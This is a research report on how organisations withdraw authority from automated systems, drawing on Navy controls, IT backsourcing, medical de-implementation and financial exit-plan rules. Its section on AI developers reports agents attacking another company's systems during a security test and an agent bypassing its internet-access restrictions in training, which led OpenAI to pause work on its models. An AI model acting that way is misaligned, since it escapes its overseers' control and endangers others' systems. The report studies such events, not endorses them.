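The US Navy decided to bring back a physical control after the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew controlled steering and thrust through touchscreens. According to a summary by US accident investigators, NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), a sailor shifting control of the propellers to another station accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, though it was available throughout. The throttles for the two sides of the ship were also set differently, which helped push it into the tanker's path.

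When the Navy surveyed its crews, they most often asked for physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who said the Navy had made the controls "overly complex". He described the replacement as a relatively easy kit to install, and the Navy planned to fit the first one in summer 2020.

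Fitting it to the whole class of ships took much longer. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) reports that in May 2023, almost six years after the collision, sailors from another destroyer, USS Fitzgerald, were practising on land because their ship did not have the new system yet.

The new throttles make it easier for sailors to use authority they already had, since the touchscreens had never decided the ship's speed or course. Manual control was not always safer. The McCain was in a backup manual mode that lacked a safeguard against accidentally transferring the steering, and investigators recommended computer-assisted steering except in emergencies. They mainly blamed poor training and oversight, although PassageMaker reproduces a finding that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely.

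The Navy had begun returning to celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, before the collision. According to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the fleet stopped teaching it in 2006 and resumed training ships' navigators in 2011. The Naval Academy followed in 2015. Officials were worried about cyber attacks, and one instructor said of the computers that "there's no backup". According to Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, the academy's programme lasted three hours, which is hardly enough to make anyone proficient.

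The Navy has since gone much further. SURFPAC's Navy article *Stars Guide Essex Home* reports that USS Essex spent six days without GPS or electronic navigation while sailing more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii towards San Diego during its 2021–22 deployment. A course supervisor from the Navy's surface warfare school was on board, so the crew may have had expert help. In 2026 the school lengthened its navigation course from five weeks to seven, including sextant practice, according to the U.S. Department of War.

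This lets a captain ignore GPS when it seems wrong, but it does not narrow the authority GPS has on an ordinary day. The Navy also had an advantage over AccComp's accountants because the sky had not changed in the meantime, while the accountants had to learn current tax rules before they could resume their old task.

### AI developers restrict their own agents

An AI agent acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Without them, the model can still answer questions but can do little else. Taking tools away therefore narrows an agent's authority while keeping the model.

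OpenAI restricted work on its own models several times in 2026, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a security test. In early August it paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

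Later that month, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The pause covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording covers using the models as agents, although the press mostly described a pause in training. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the end date open. It also shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

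Anthropic took similar steps in the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

These pauses are evidence that developers can restrict their strongest models and accept delays to their own work. They are much weaker evidence that authority can be withdrawn from AI once workflows depend on it. The September pause applied only to OpenAI's most capable models, so its staff could presumably still use older ones. Most of the work the two companies stopped was also research and training, which can wait a few weeks more easily than benefit payments or a customer's daily operations.

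### Whether the limits last

How long a limit lasts probably depends on who can loosen it, and what they lose by leaving it in place.

| System | Main way of cutting authority | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Operating mode and human approval | Crews can change the mode; the Air Force controls permission to fire |
| MCAS | Limits written into the software | Boeing, with regulators' approval |
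| AI developers' own agents | Pauses and removal of tools | The developer |

The Army's original guidance against automatic mode lasted about seven years, until crews faced a threat they could not handle without it. The Air Force's control over firing has lasted longer and was still in place in 2017, probably in part because a Patriot commander under pressure cannot overrule another service. But Patriot did not face a heavy missile attack in the rest of the 2003 campaign, and such an attack would again give commanders a strong reason to let the system fire automatically.

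The limits on MCAS look more durable because neither a pilot nor an airline can raise them. An AI developer can often restore an agent's tools by changing settings, and it loses time and revenue while they are off. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and had announced another pause by 25 September. This suggests that its safeguards were inadequate when it restarted. It doesn't prove that OpenAI gave in to commercial pressure, since the company may have honestly thought the safeguards were adequate.

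Human approval can also erode while the rule requiring it stays in force. For roughly 20 years, American air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that Hawley says nobody clearly defined. He writes that in practice officials could treat the requirement as met if "a warm body" was at the controls. Tests with unexpected events revealed the problem, which a check that an operator was present would have missed.

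## What happens when outsourced work is taken back in-house

Few organizations have tried to take a whole task back from an AI system, but many have taken work back from outside contractors, which is called backsourcing. Backsourcing is a useful precedent because an organization that outsources a task gives up the staff who did it and gradually forgets how to do it, much like one that automates. To take the task back, it has to find people and rebuild routines while keeping the service going. Surveys of hundreds of companies and thousands of local governments give some evidence of how often organizations reverse outsourcing and why.

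### JPMorgan Chase and IBM

In December 2002 the American bank JPMorgan Chase announced that IBM would run much of the bank's IT, including data centres, networks and help desks. Press reports valued the seven-year contract at $5 billion. The trade magazine Baseline reported that about 4,000 of the bank's employees and contractors would move to IBM.

CIO's *Backsourcing Pain* follows one of them, network engineer David Rosario, who had to interview at IBM for the job he already did. IBM told him his job was safe for the foreseeable future, but told others that theirs would probably end within a year or two, and some of them left as soon as they could. IBM later cut the pay of most of the consultants working for the bank and let many of them go.

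In July 2004 JPMorgan merged with Bank One, and two Bank One executives took charge of deciding whether to keep JPMorgan's outsourcing contract with IBM. Jamie Dimon, who became president of the merged bank, had cancelled a $2 billion IT contract with IBM and AT&T in 2002 (McDougall, 2004, *Chase Cancels IBM Outsourcing Deal, True To Its President's Form*). Austin Adams, who became head of IT, had taken work back from outsourcers six times at previous companies, according to *JPMorgan Reclaims IT* (Gibson, 2004). In September the bank announced that it was ending the JPMorgan contract, 21 months after it began.

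IBM's performance was apparently not the main reason the bank took the work back. A column in Baseline argues that IBM was doing its job, and that the bank wanted to use Bank One's cost-cutting skill to help find the $2.2 billion a year in savings that executives had called for to justify the merger. Adams said cost was only part of the reason and that the bank also wanted closer control of its technology. He saw no point in paying IBM's margins on hardware and software when the merged bank was big enough to negotiate its own discounts.

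The merger also made it much easier to take the work back. Bank One had invested more than $500 million in three data centres, and its managers had experience bringing IT staff back in-house. JPMorgan therefore acquired an organization that already did this kind of work instead of having to rebuild one. Adams told Gibson that his approach would not suit every company, because a company has to be large enough to attract good IT staff and its senior managers have to agree on keeping the work in-house.

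### How well the return went

About a year later, JPMorgan told Baseline that its computing was as efficient as it had been under IBM. The bank had completed 500 system conversions, including a project IBM had begun to move 94 million credit card accounts to one system. It said it was saving the 15% to 20% margins it had paid when buying hardware and software through IBM, though Adams thought it was too early to calculate the total savings.

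Current and former employees gave CIO a less positive account, describing several years of low morale and reduced productivity. Managers had spent years preparing for the outsourcing and then reorganizing to undo it. Some IT projects slowed, and some everyday tasks did not get done. A spokesperson for the bank denied that there had been a struggle, saying the IBM staff who returned "simply changed employers, not jobs".

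These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The employees were describing the outsourcing, the merger and the return together, so not all the problems they described can be blamed on backsourcing. For example, Rosario's job was one of 12 that his department planned to cut after he came back, and he knew that Bank One employees were doing the same work. The bank's figures suggest that it could still run its systems and finish large projects, which it could have done even with a lot of unhappiness and delay.

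The bank also claimed to have brought back almost all of the 4,000 people originally assigned to IBM. That is hard to reconcile with the early departures and the dismissed consultants, unless the number who left was small or the bank was counting positions rather than people.

Even so, the spokesperson's remark helps explain why the bank could take the work back so soon. Most of the staff had kept doing the work on the bank's own systems during their less than two years with IBM, and they brought that experience back.

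### Why companies bring work back, or don't

Ralph Schonenbach, who ran an outsourcing consultancy, told CIO that taking work back in-house can be so disruptive that most organizations don't do it. Surveys of IT managers partly support this, suggesting that the cost of leaving a contractor discourages companies from doing so.

*The strategic choice to continue outsourcing, switch vendors, or backsource* (2010) compares companies that stayed with a contractor, moved to another, or brought the work in-house. The switching costs it considers include finding new staff and learning to do the work internally. When these costs were high, companies most preferred to stay with their contractor and least preferred to bring the work in-house. Their preference for changing contractors depended on the type of cost.

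von Bary, Westner and Strahringer (2019), in *How Decision Maker's Personal Preferences Influence the Decision to Backsource IT Services*, surveyed 251 experts in several countries and also found that high switching costs made backsourcing less likely. They had expected poor service and a bad relationship with the contractor to make it more likely, but found no significant support for either. They also describe earlier research on companies that were unhappy with their contractors but felt trapped, and took the work back only after a crisis such as the failure of a large project.

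An older survey of 160 managers responsible for developing software (Whitten, 2004) seems to contradict this. Ending a contract was associated with poor communication, lateness and unreliability, but also with high switching costs, which is the opposite of what one would expect if those costs keep customers in place.

The survey's questions about costs may explain that second result. Managers who had brought work in-house described what had happened, such as how long it took to find new employees, while those who had kept their contractor presumably had to imagine it. The managers who had been through the change may simply have known more about its costs.

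The results on poor service may also be compatible. Whitten's result combines companies that changed contractor with companies that took the work back, while von Bary and colleagues count a company that changes contractor as still outsourcing. Poor service could therefore drive customers to leave a contractor without making them more likely to do the work themselves. If AI deployers behave the same way, those disappointed with a model will usually switch to another model rather than return the work to people.

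The JPMorgan case suggests that who makes the decision also matters. Bringing work back can amount to admitting that outsourcing it was a mistake, and Dimon and Adams had no part in signing the IBM contract. Both also believed in keeping IT in-house. However, von Bary and colleagues tested whether a decision maker's preference for internal IT changes how the other factors affect the decision, and found no significant effect. A change of leadership may therefore matter less in general than it seems to have mattered at JPMorgan.

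None of these surveys shows how common backsourcing is. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Offshoring IT Services*, cite a 2006 study by Whitten and Leidner as finding that 34% of the American and Canadian firms surveyed had done it. The share in Whitten's 2004 sample was almost the same, at 53 of 160, but the survey's design partly determined that number. When managers had experienced several outcomes, Whitten chose which questionnaire to send them, aiming for about 30% on backsourcing. If the 2006 study used the same responses, which seems likely, its 34% is weak evidence about companies in general.

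### How often local governments take services back

American local governments offer better evidence. The International City/County Management Association surveys them every five years about more than 60 services, from refuse collection to health care. Warner and Hefetz (2012) found in *Insourcing and outsourcing* that between 2002 and 2007 governments took services back in-house about as often as they newly contracted them out.

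Warner (2017), in *Lessons Learned from ICMA's Alternative Service Delivery Surveys*, gives figures for the next five years, as shares of all the services compared:

| | Public in 2012 | Contracted out in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Public in 2007 | 49% | 11% |
| Contracted out in 2007 | 10% | 30% |

In 2007, local governments were contracting out 40% of the services. By 2012, they had taken back a quarter of those. They took services back from companies twice as often as from other local governments.

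The pace may have slowed since. In the 2017 survey, 14% of governments said they had brought a service back, down from 18% in 2012 (Warner and Aldag, 2018, *Results of ICMA's 2017 Alternative Service Delivery Survey*). These are percentages of governments rather than services, so they can't be compared with the figure of a quarter. Over the same period, the share of governments that evaluated their private contracts fell from 37% to 25%. The drop in services brought back could therefore mean that contractors improved or that governments noticed fewer of their failures.

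When asked why they had taken services back, 54% of these governments cited unsatisfactory quality, 46% cited insufficient savings, and only 21% cited strong political support. Quality matters more here than in von Bary and colleagues' results, though officials may prefer to cite it because it is easy to defend.

Another 22% said that their own staff had made a successful proposal to do the work. Such proposals are possible only if a government still employs people who know the service well enough. Many governments keep that capacity by dividing a service between their own staff and a contractor. A city's crews might collect refuse in some districts while a company collects it in the rest. If the company fails, the city already has drivers, lorries and a good idea of what the work should cost. Warner and Hefetz conclude that this mixed delivery encourages competition and lets a government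 provide the service itself if a contract fails.

These figures show how many services were taken back in-house, but they don't measure how well those services ran afterwards. They still show that taking back delegated work can be a routine management decision, at least for services like these. Whether it can become routine for work delegated to AI depends on how similar AI systems are to contractors.

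### Knowledge that can be rehired

A contractor's employees practise the task every day and gradually learn things about the client that nobody else knows, such as which of its systems tend to fail together. This makes the contractor harder to leave, as von Bary and colleagues point out, but the client can offer jobs to the people who have the knowledge it lacks. In the earlier research that von Bary and colleagues review, the factors that make backsourcing succeed include a plan for hiring or rehiring staff and a proper transfer of knowledge.

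A deployer can't hire a model's knowledge in this way. If the model has done the whole task for several years, the provider may have nobody who has ever done it. Its engineers know how to train and run models, but not how to assess the deployer's insurance claims. The deployer has to look for its own former staff or people who do similar work elsewhere.

An organisation that takes work back from an AI system may still have the system's logs and outputs. An insurer with five years of automated claims decisions would know how many claims arrive each month, of what kinds, and how much it paid on each. New staff could practise on old claims and compare their answers with the system's. But if the system had regularly underpaid one type of claim, the staff would learn to do the same unless someone checked the decisions first. A contractor's employee who moves in-house with the work can also be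 wrong, but can answer questions about why they handled a case as they did.

JPMorgan's experience is therefore a poor guide to taking work back from AI. The Finnish accounting firm AccComp is a closer comparison, because nobody there had been doing its calculations by hand.

### What the work costs afterwards

Outsourcing usually changes who employs the people doing the work, whereas automation removes many of them. In an invented example, a contractor pays ten people £40,000 a year each and adds a 20% margin, so the client pays £480,000 a year. If the client hires all ten on the same pay, it saves £80,000 a year. If software does the same work for £80,000 a year, returning it to ten people on that pay costs an extra £320,000 a year, not counting any cost of making the switch.

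Some contractors are much cheaper than the client's own staff because they pay lower wages or work from another country, and leaving them looks more like leaving an AI system. But nearly half of the local governments that took services back said contracting had not saved them enough, so many of them had little to lose. A deployer whose AI system saves most of the wages would have much more to lose. The rate at which local governments took services back, a quarter in five years, therefore probably overestimates how often organizations will return work from AI to people.

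### Handing over while the system still runs

AI has one clear advantage over a contractor, which is that software stays available until someone turns it off. The deployer can therefore choose how long the handover lasts, as long as the provider doesn't end the service first. People, by contrast, may leave when they hear that their jobs are ending, as some JPMorgan staff did during the move to IBM, and take their knowledge with them before the handover is finished.

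An organisation taking work back from an AI system can also have staff and the system work on the same cases. A client could ask a contractor to do this, but it would be paying two teams, whereas running a model alongside new staff costs fairly little on top of their wages. Staff could start with a tenth of the cases and take on more as their results improved. They would have to decide without first seeing the system's answer, as DWP's reviewers do, because otherwise they could copy it and appear competent.

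If AccComp had kept its old program running alongside its accountants, the step they left out would probably have shown up in the first set of accounts.

Such a comparison has limits. When staff and the system disagree, somebody still has to find out which is right, and even when they agree, both may be wrong. Running the system for longer gives the deployer time to find and train staff, but the deployer still has to do that work and pay for both in the meantime.

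### Where the precedent holds

The findings on switching costs probably apply to AI, and may understate the problem. Companies are reluctant to leave a contractor because they would have to recruit and train staff, even though they may be able to hire some of the contractor's people. A deployer that gives up an AI system also has to recruit and train staff, but has no contractor's employees to hire.

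Mixed delivery should also help with AI, but how the deployer divides the work matters. A city crew collects much the same refuse as the contractor's crew in the next district, so each could learn the other's round quickly. Companies tend to divide work with AI by difficulty, giving the system the simple cases and people the rest. Those people could probably handle the simple cases too, so the company keeps much of the skill. But it may have far too few people to take the simple cases back, since these are usually most of the volume.

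## Why entrenched medical practices are slow to be abandoned

A hospital can usually give up a harmful treatment more easily than a city can take back its refuse collection, because nobody has to take over the work. Doctors also tend to have better evidence than most managers, since a large randomized trial can show whether a treatment does more harm than good. Medicine is therefore useful for studying willingness separately from ability, by checking whether people who can stop and have good reason to stop actually do.

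### Removing, replacing, reducing and restricting

De-implementation means deliberately reducing or ending an established practice. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) cites an analysis of 1,344 journal articles that assessed a medical practice. Of these, 363 tested a practice that was already standard, and 146 of those (40%) contradicted it. Journals probably favour surprising results, so the share across all of medicine may be lower.

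Research on abandoning medical practices is scattered. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 publications and counted 43 terms for abandoning a practice, most commonly "disinvest".

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) lists four strategies that researchers now often distinguish: removing, replacing, reducing and restricting. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug, switch to another, prescribe it less often, or prescribe it only for certain patients. Replacing corresponds to substitution of an AI system, and reducing and restricting correspond to narrowing. Removing a treatment isn't quite the same as reversion, because it may leave no work for anyone to take back.

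### What holds a practice in place

Doctors often treat stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion, by widening the narrowed heart artery and inserting a small mesh tube called a stent. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that doing this routinely was no better than starting with drugs. According to Prasad and Ioannidis, the number of these procedures in the United States fell by 13% in the following month but had returned to its old level by 2010. One study in Niven and colleagues' review found a fall that lasted for up to two years, so the rebound may not have happened everywhere.

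Supporters of stents criticized COURAGE's methods and later pointed to a 2012 trial in which stents reduced the need for further procedures. Prasad and Ioannidis reply that the two trials had similar results. Doctors had to place 10 stents to avoid one later procedure in the newer trial and 12 in COURAGE, and the newer trial found no difference in heart attacks, strokes or cardiac deaths. They propose that reviving a contradicted practice should require evidence at least as rigorous as the evidence against it. They concede that some groups of patients may benefit from a treatment that fails overall, and that their own opinions may be biased.

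Clinicians' beliefs only partly explain why entrenched practices persist. Montini and Graham (2015), in *Entrenched practices and other biases*, studied radical mastectomy, an extensive operation for breast cancer that surgeons kept performing after evidence had accumulated against it. They concluded that historical, economic, professional and social forces beyond individual clinicians' control kept the operation in use.

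Whether a medical practice is abandoned can depend on the hospital and its patients. Niven and colleagues' review includes a study in which blood transfusions for critically ill patients became less common after an unfavourable trial, but only in hospitals that treated many such patients. In another study, a hospital's characteristics and how it was funded were associated with whether it gave up an ineffective breathing treatment. After bad news about menopausal hormone therapy, better-educated women were more likely to stop taking it.

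Payment rules can also keep a practice from becoming entrenched. In 2005 US regulators allowed doctors to use the Wingspan stent, a device for narrowed arteries in the brain, based on a single study with no control group. The public insurer Medicare decided in 2006 to pay for the procedure only within a randomized trial. In that trial, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those given medical treatment alone. Prasad and Ioannidis report that only a few hundred Americans had received the device by then, whereas millions had received heart stents for stable angina.

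### Tight blood-sugar control

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, reported that using insulin to keep it between 80 and 110 mg/dL cut deaths in hospital by 34%. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, described the trial's limits in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control* (2009). The trial took place in one surgical intensive care unit, the staff knew which patients were getting the treatment, and each nurse looked after one patient instead of the two usual in America. Tight control of blood sugar nevertheless became standard for intensive care patients of all kinds.

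A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, reached the opposite conclusion. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) reports that researchers randomly assigned 6,104 patients to a blood glucose target of either 81–108 mg/dL or 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) affected 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others.

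*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined how American hospitals responded to the two trials. It used records of 353,464 patients admitted to 113 intensive care units between 2001 and 2012, and classified each patient by their most extreme blood-sugar reading on the first day. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients were in the tight range. Afterwards that share grew by a relative 1.7% a quarter, which would bring it to about 28% after seven years if the growth compounded.

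After the NICE-SUGAR trial, the share of patients in the tight blood sugar range did not change, but the share with low blood sugar (below 70 mg/dL) immediately fell by 22%. Staff may have become more careful to avoid the most obvious harm while keeping the practice that caused it.

2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature* points out a weakness in the study, which used blood-sugar readings as a stand-in for insulin treatment. Some patients have readings in the tight range without anyone aiming for them, as the 17.2% share before the Leuven trial suggests. But if hospitals had largely given up tight control, the share should have moved back towards that figure.

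This persistence is surprising because tight control was hard work. Wachter cites a colleague's estimate that a nurse with two patients on the regimen spent about two hours of a 12-hour shift on it. Prasad and Ioannidis had suggested that clinicians might find it easier to accept evidence against a practice this cumbersome. Judging by the American records, saving effort was not enough of an incentive to abandon it.

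Wachter blamed national quality initiatives for spreading tight blood sugar control too early. In a comment on his article, Dr. Bratzler, a specialist in quality measures, disputed this. The only national measure he knew of set a limit of 200 mg/dL after heart surgery, which was looser than the target for NICE-SUGAR's control group. He thought some hospitals might have written stricter protocols themselves. If so, they could have rewritten them without waiting for a national body.

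Another reader commented in January 2010 that his unit aimed for 90–130 mg/dL with a computerized insulin system, and that fewer than 1% of its patients had low blood sugar. He thought NICE-SUGAR had shown only that low blood sugar is dangerous. One anonymous comment proves little, but many AI deployers could argue, as he did, that the evidence of harm comes from someone else's system and theirs works better. This argument is hard to dismiss without local data because it is sometimes true.

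*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* covers 176,505 patients in 49 intensive care units, none of which practised intensive glucose control before or after the NICE-SUGAR trial, so these units had no such practice to abandon. ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) describes a commentary that recommends phasing in new practices gradually and waiting for several good trials where possible.

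### Menopausal hormone therapy

Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause, and by the 1990s many doctors also believed it protected women's long-term health. According to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004), American pharmacies filled 90 million hormone therapy prescriptions for about 15 million women in 1999.

One trial in the Women's Health Initiative tested oestrogen plus progestin, the most common combination of hormones. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the trial recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and was meant to last eight and a half years. The researchers stopped it early after finding higher risks of breast cancer, stroke, blood clots and heart disease. Overall, the hormones caused 19 extra serious health events a year for every 10,000 women, but didn't affect the total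 number of deaths.

Hormone therapy use fell within months of the 2002 results. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, were 66% lower than a year earlier. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, were 33% lower, although the results were about the combination. The decline lasted. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimates that 26.9% of postmenopausal American women used hormone therapy in 1999 and 4.7% in 2020.

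The decline in hormone therapy prescriptions may have gone too far. Later evidence suggested that younger women within ten years of menopause could take hormones without additional risk, but the *Brazilian Guideline on Menopausal Cardiovascular Health* (2024) notes that prescriptions did not recover. Hormone therapy is still the most effective treatment for hot flushes, according to *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea*, so some women have probably gone without a treatment that would have helped them. People who distrust a whole category after one bad result can abandon useful things along with harmful ones, and they could do the same with AI systems.

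### Why one practice fell and the other stayed

The size of the harm doesn't explain why the use of hormone therapy collapsed and the use of tight blood-sugar control did not, since only tight control measurably raised deaths. It caused one extra death for every 38 patients, which is hard to notice in a ward where a quarter of similar patients die anyway.

Several other differences probably mattered more:

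- A woman could stop taking her pills without asking anyone, whereas a patient in intensive care could hardly refuse an insulin protocol. One study in Niven and colleagues' review could not tell whether patients or doctors had started the decline in hormone use, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.
- Women who took hormones only to prevent disease could simply stop. Intensive care staff still had to treat very high blood sugar, so they had to choose a looser target and keep to it.
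- Hormone manufacturers cut their promotional spending substantially after the 2002 results. This may have sped up the fall, though companies also had less reason to advertise a product that doctors were abandoning.

Publicity may have mattered too, because use of hormone therapy fell much less after the first unfavorable trial than after the second. In Marin County, California, use of the combined hormones fell by 14% between 1998, when the first trial was published, and 2001, and by 57% between 2002 and 2006–07, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. The second period was longer, and the 2002 trial studied healthy women, so its results applied to far more people. But the pills were the same both times, so something other than the difficulty of stopping must explain much of the difference.

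### What deliberate efforts achieve

Evidence of harm can lead doctors to use a practice less. Niven and colleagues' review found 27 studies that tracked a practice after evidence showed it to be harmful, and use fell in 25 of them. But 15 of the 27 were about either hormone therapy or anti-inflammatory painkillers, so the studies cover fewer than 27 practices. Even after use falls, many patients may still receive the treatment.

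The same review concludes that active efforts to end a practice work best. Use of the practice fell in all 13 studies of such efforts and in 23 of the 26 studies without one, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Nine of the 13 efforts were market withdrawals, which made a drug unavailable whether or not doctors had changed their minds about it.

Randomized trials are better evidence of what persuasion can do. Raudasoja and colleagues found 140 trials of efforts to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments with little or no benefit. More than half aimed to reduce antibiotic use. One strategy, audit and feedback, involves measuring how often clinicians use a practice and showing them the results.

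| Strategy | Trials combined | Estimated change in use (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Both | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Both, plus educating patients | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

Even the best-supported combination leaves about three-quarters of the unwanted care in place. The results varied so much that a new programme of any of these kinds might have no effect. Half of the trials followed clinicians for less than ten months, so they provide little evidence about whether old habits return.

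Publishing a list of things not to do probably achieves less. In the best-known campaign, Choosing Wisely, medical societies name tests and treatments in their own specialties that doctors should avoid or question. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has issued similar "do not do" recommendations. A study in Niven and colleagues' review found that reminders about several of them were not associated with any change in practice. Raudasoja and colleagues note that earlier reviews, including one of Choosing Wisely projects, also suggested that combining strategies works better than using one.

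Hospitals can also change the software that doctors use. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found 50 studies of measures such as alerts and changes to order sets, the ready-made lists from which doctors choose tests and drugs. Raudasoja and colleagues pooled four trials that paired clinician education with decision support and estimated a 16% reduction in low-value care, but the true effect could have been anything from a 55% reduction to a 37% increase. Doctors can ignore an alert more easily than they can work around a missing option, so these trials may understate what a hospital could achieve by changing its defaults.

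A ready replacement also seems to help doctors abandon a practice. In several studies reviewed by Niven and colleagues, doctors who gave up one blood-pressure drug prescribed more of others. These studies can't show that doctors would have kept the old drug without an alternative, but the pattern resembles what happened with AI suppliers, where users who lost one model mostly moved to another.

### Where software differs from a habit

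A hospital administrator can't switch off doctors' habits the way they could disable an AI tool for every doctor at once. The nearest medical equivalent to disabling the tool is withdrawing a drug from the market. Even after reports that the diet drugs fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine caused harm, doctors prescribed them as before until the drugs were withdrawn. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice*, a study of patients with septic shock at a London hospital, found that steroid use fell after an unfavourable trial, while use of the drug activated protein C stopped completely after both an unfavourable trial and the drug's withdrawal.

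An AI tool can be switched off centrally, so the slow decline of medical habits makes stopping the tool look harder than it is. But that helps only if the person in control wants to switch it off. Administrators may be reluctant because they chose the tool, promised savings from it, or heard from staff that it works well locally. Once it is off, staff can also find their own replacement, much as prescriptions for other anti-inflammatory drugs rose after the painkiller rofecoxib left the market.

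In another respect, medicine makes withdrawing AI look too easy. American hospitals barely gave up tight blood-sugar control, even though doing so would have saved nurses time. Switching off an AI tool usually gives people more work, and some of them may have lost the skill to do it, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Managers will probably hesitate longer to withdraw an AI tool than to drop a practice that takes up staff time.

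Deployers also seldom have evidence as strong as the NICE-SUGAR trial. Such evidence is easier to gather for software, because a hospital can switch a tool off on randomly chosen days and compare what happens to patients. It would have to run this test while its doctors could still work without the tool, or the comparison would mix the tool's benefits with the harm caused by doctors being out of practice. The trials that Raudasoja and colleagues combined were about drugs, scans and laboratory tests, so they don't measure how readily hospitals retire AI tools.

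## How organizations keep withdrawal possible

Most preparations for withdrawal, like a hospital's test of an AI tool, have to start while people can still work without the system. When a system is new, an organization can keep an expert or write down the old procedure fairly cheaply. A few years later, the expert may have left, and the remaining staff may not remember the procedure well enough to write it down.

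The main safeguards preserve different things:

| Safeguard | What it preserves | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained expert staff | Judgement, and people who can train others | Wages | AccComp kept a unit head who knew the task, and its team still struggled |
| Regular practice without the system | Skills and routines | Staff time and slower service | Regulators recommend it to airlines, but its effect is hard to measure |
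| Parallel manual work | Skills, procedures and a check on the system | Wages for the manual share | Local governments use it with contractors |
| Interchangeable suppliers | The automated service | Integration and testing | The Pentagon replaced Claude |
| Tested exit plans | Contract rights and a known sequence of steps | Planning and tests | Financial regulators require them, but a test may not include manual work |
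| Expiry dates | A fixed occasion to decide | Regular reviews | The Post Office kept extending its Horizon contract |

One safeguard can't always replace another. A bank with three AI suppliers and no trained staff can cope if one supplier fails, but not if a court orders it to have people make the decisions.

### Exit plans for banks and insurers

An exit plan is a written and preferably tested plan for leaving a supplier or system without stopping the service. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have such plans. The act covers information and communication technology services that firms buy from others, which would probably include a hosted AI model.

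Article 28 of DORA first deals with the right to leave. A firm must be able to end an ICT contract in any of four situations:

- the provider seriously breaches the law or the contract;
- the firm's monitoring finds changes that could affect the service;
- the provider has shown weaknesses in managing its own ICT risks;
- the contract stops the regulator from supervising the firm effectively.

For services that support critical or important functions, Article 28 also requires an exit strategy. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It has to test its exit plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It also needs a plan for moving the service and its data to another provider or back in-house.

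A firm that brings an ICT service in-house runs the technology itself. A bank could replace a hosted fraud model with an open-weight model on its own servers without its staff having to relearn how to spot fraud. Article 28 separately requires contingency measures to keep the business going, which could include manual work but do not have to.

Article 30 requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. This would help a customer whose provider wants to leave for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with Cursor. It would probably not have helped customers of Fable 5, because a provider may have to obey a government order even if that breaches its contracts.

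The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) sets more detailed rules. A firm needs a separate exit plan for each contract that supports a critical or important function. The plan must be realistic, allow for an unexpected end to the contract, and fit the contract's exit timetable. The firm must also keep enough skill to oversee these contracts, but a manager can check a supplier's performance reports without being able to do the supplier's work.

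Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, comes closer to asking about staff. Its supervisory statement SS2/21, *Outsourcing and third party risk management*, separates two kinds of exit. A firm makes a stressed exit when, for example, its provider becomes insolvent, and a non-stressed exit when it chooses to leave for commercial, performance or strategic reasons.

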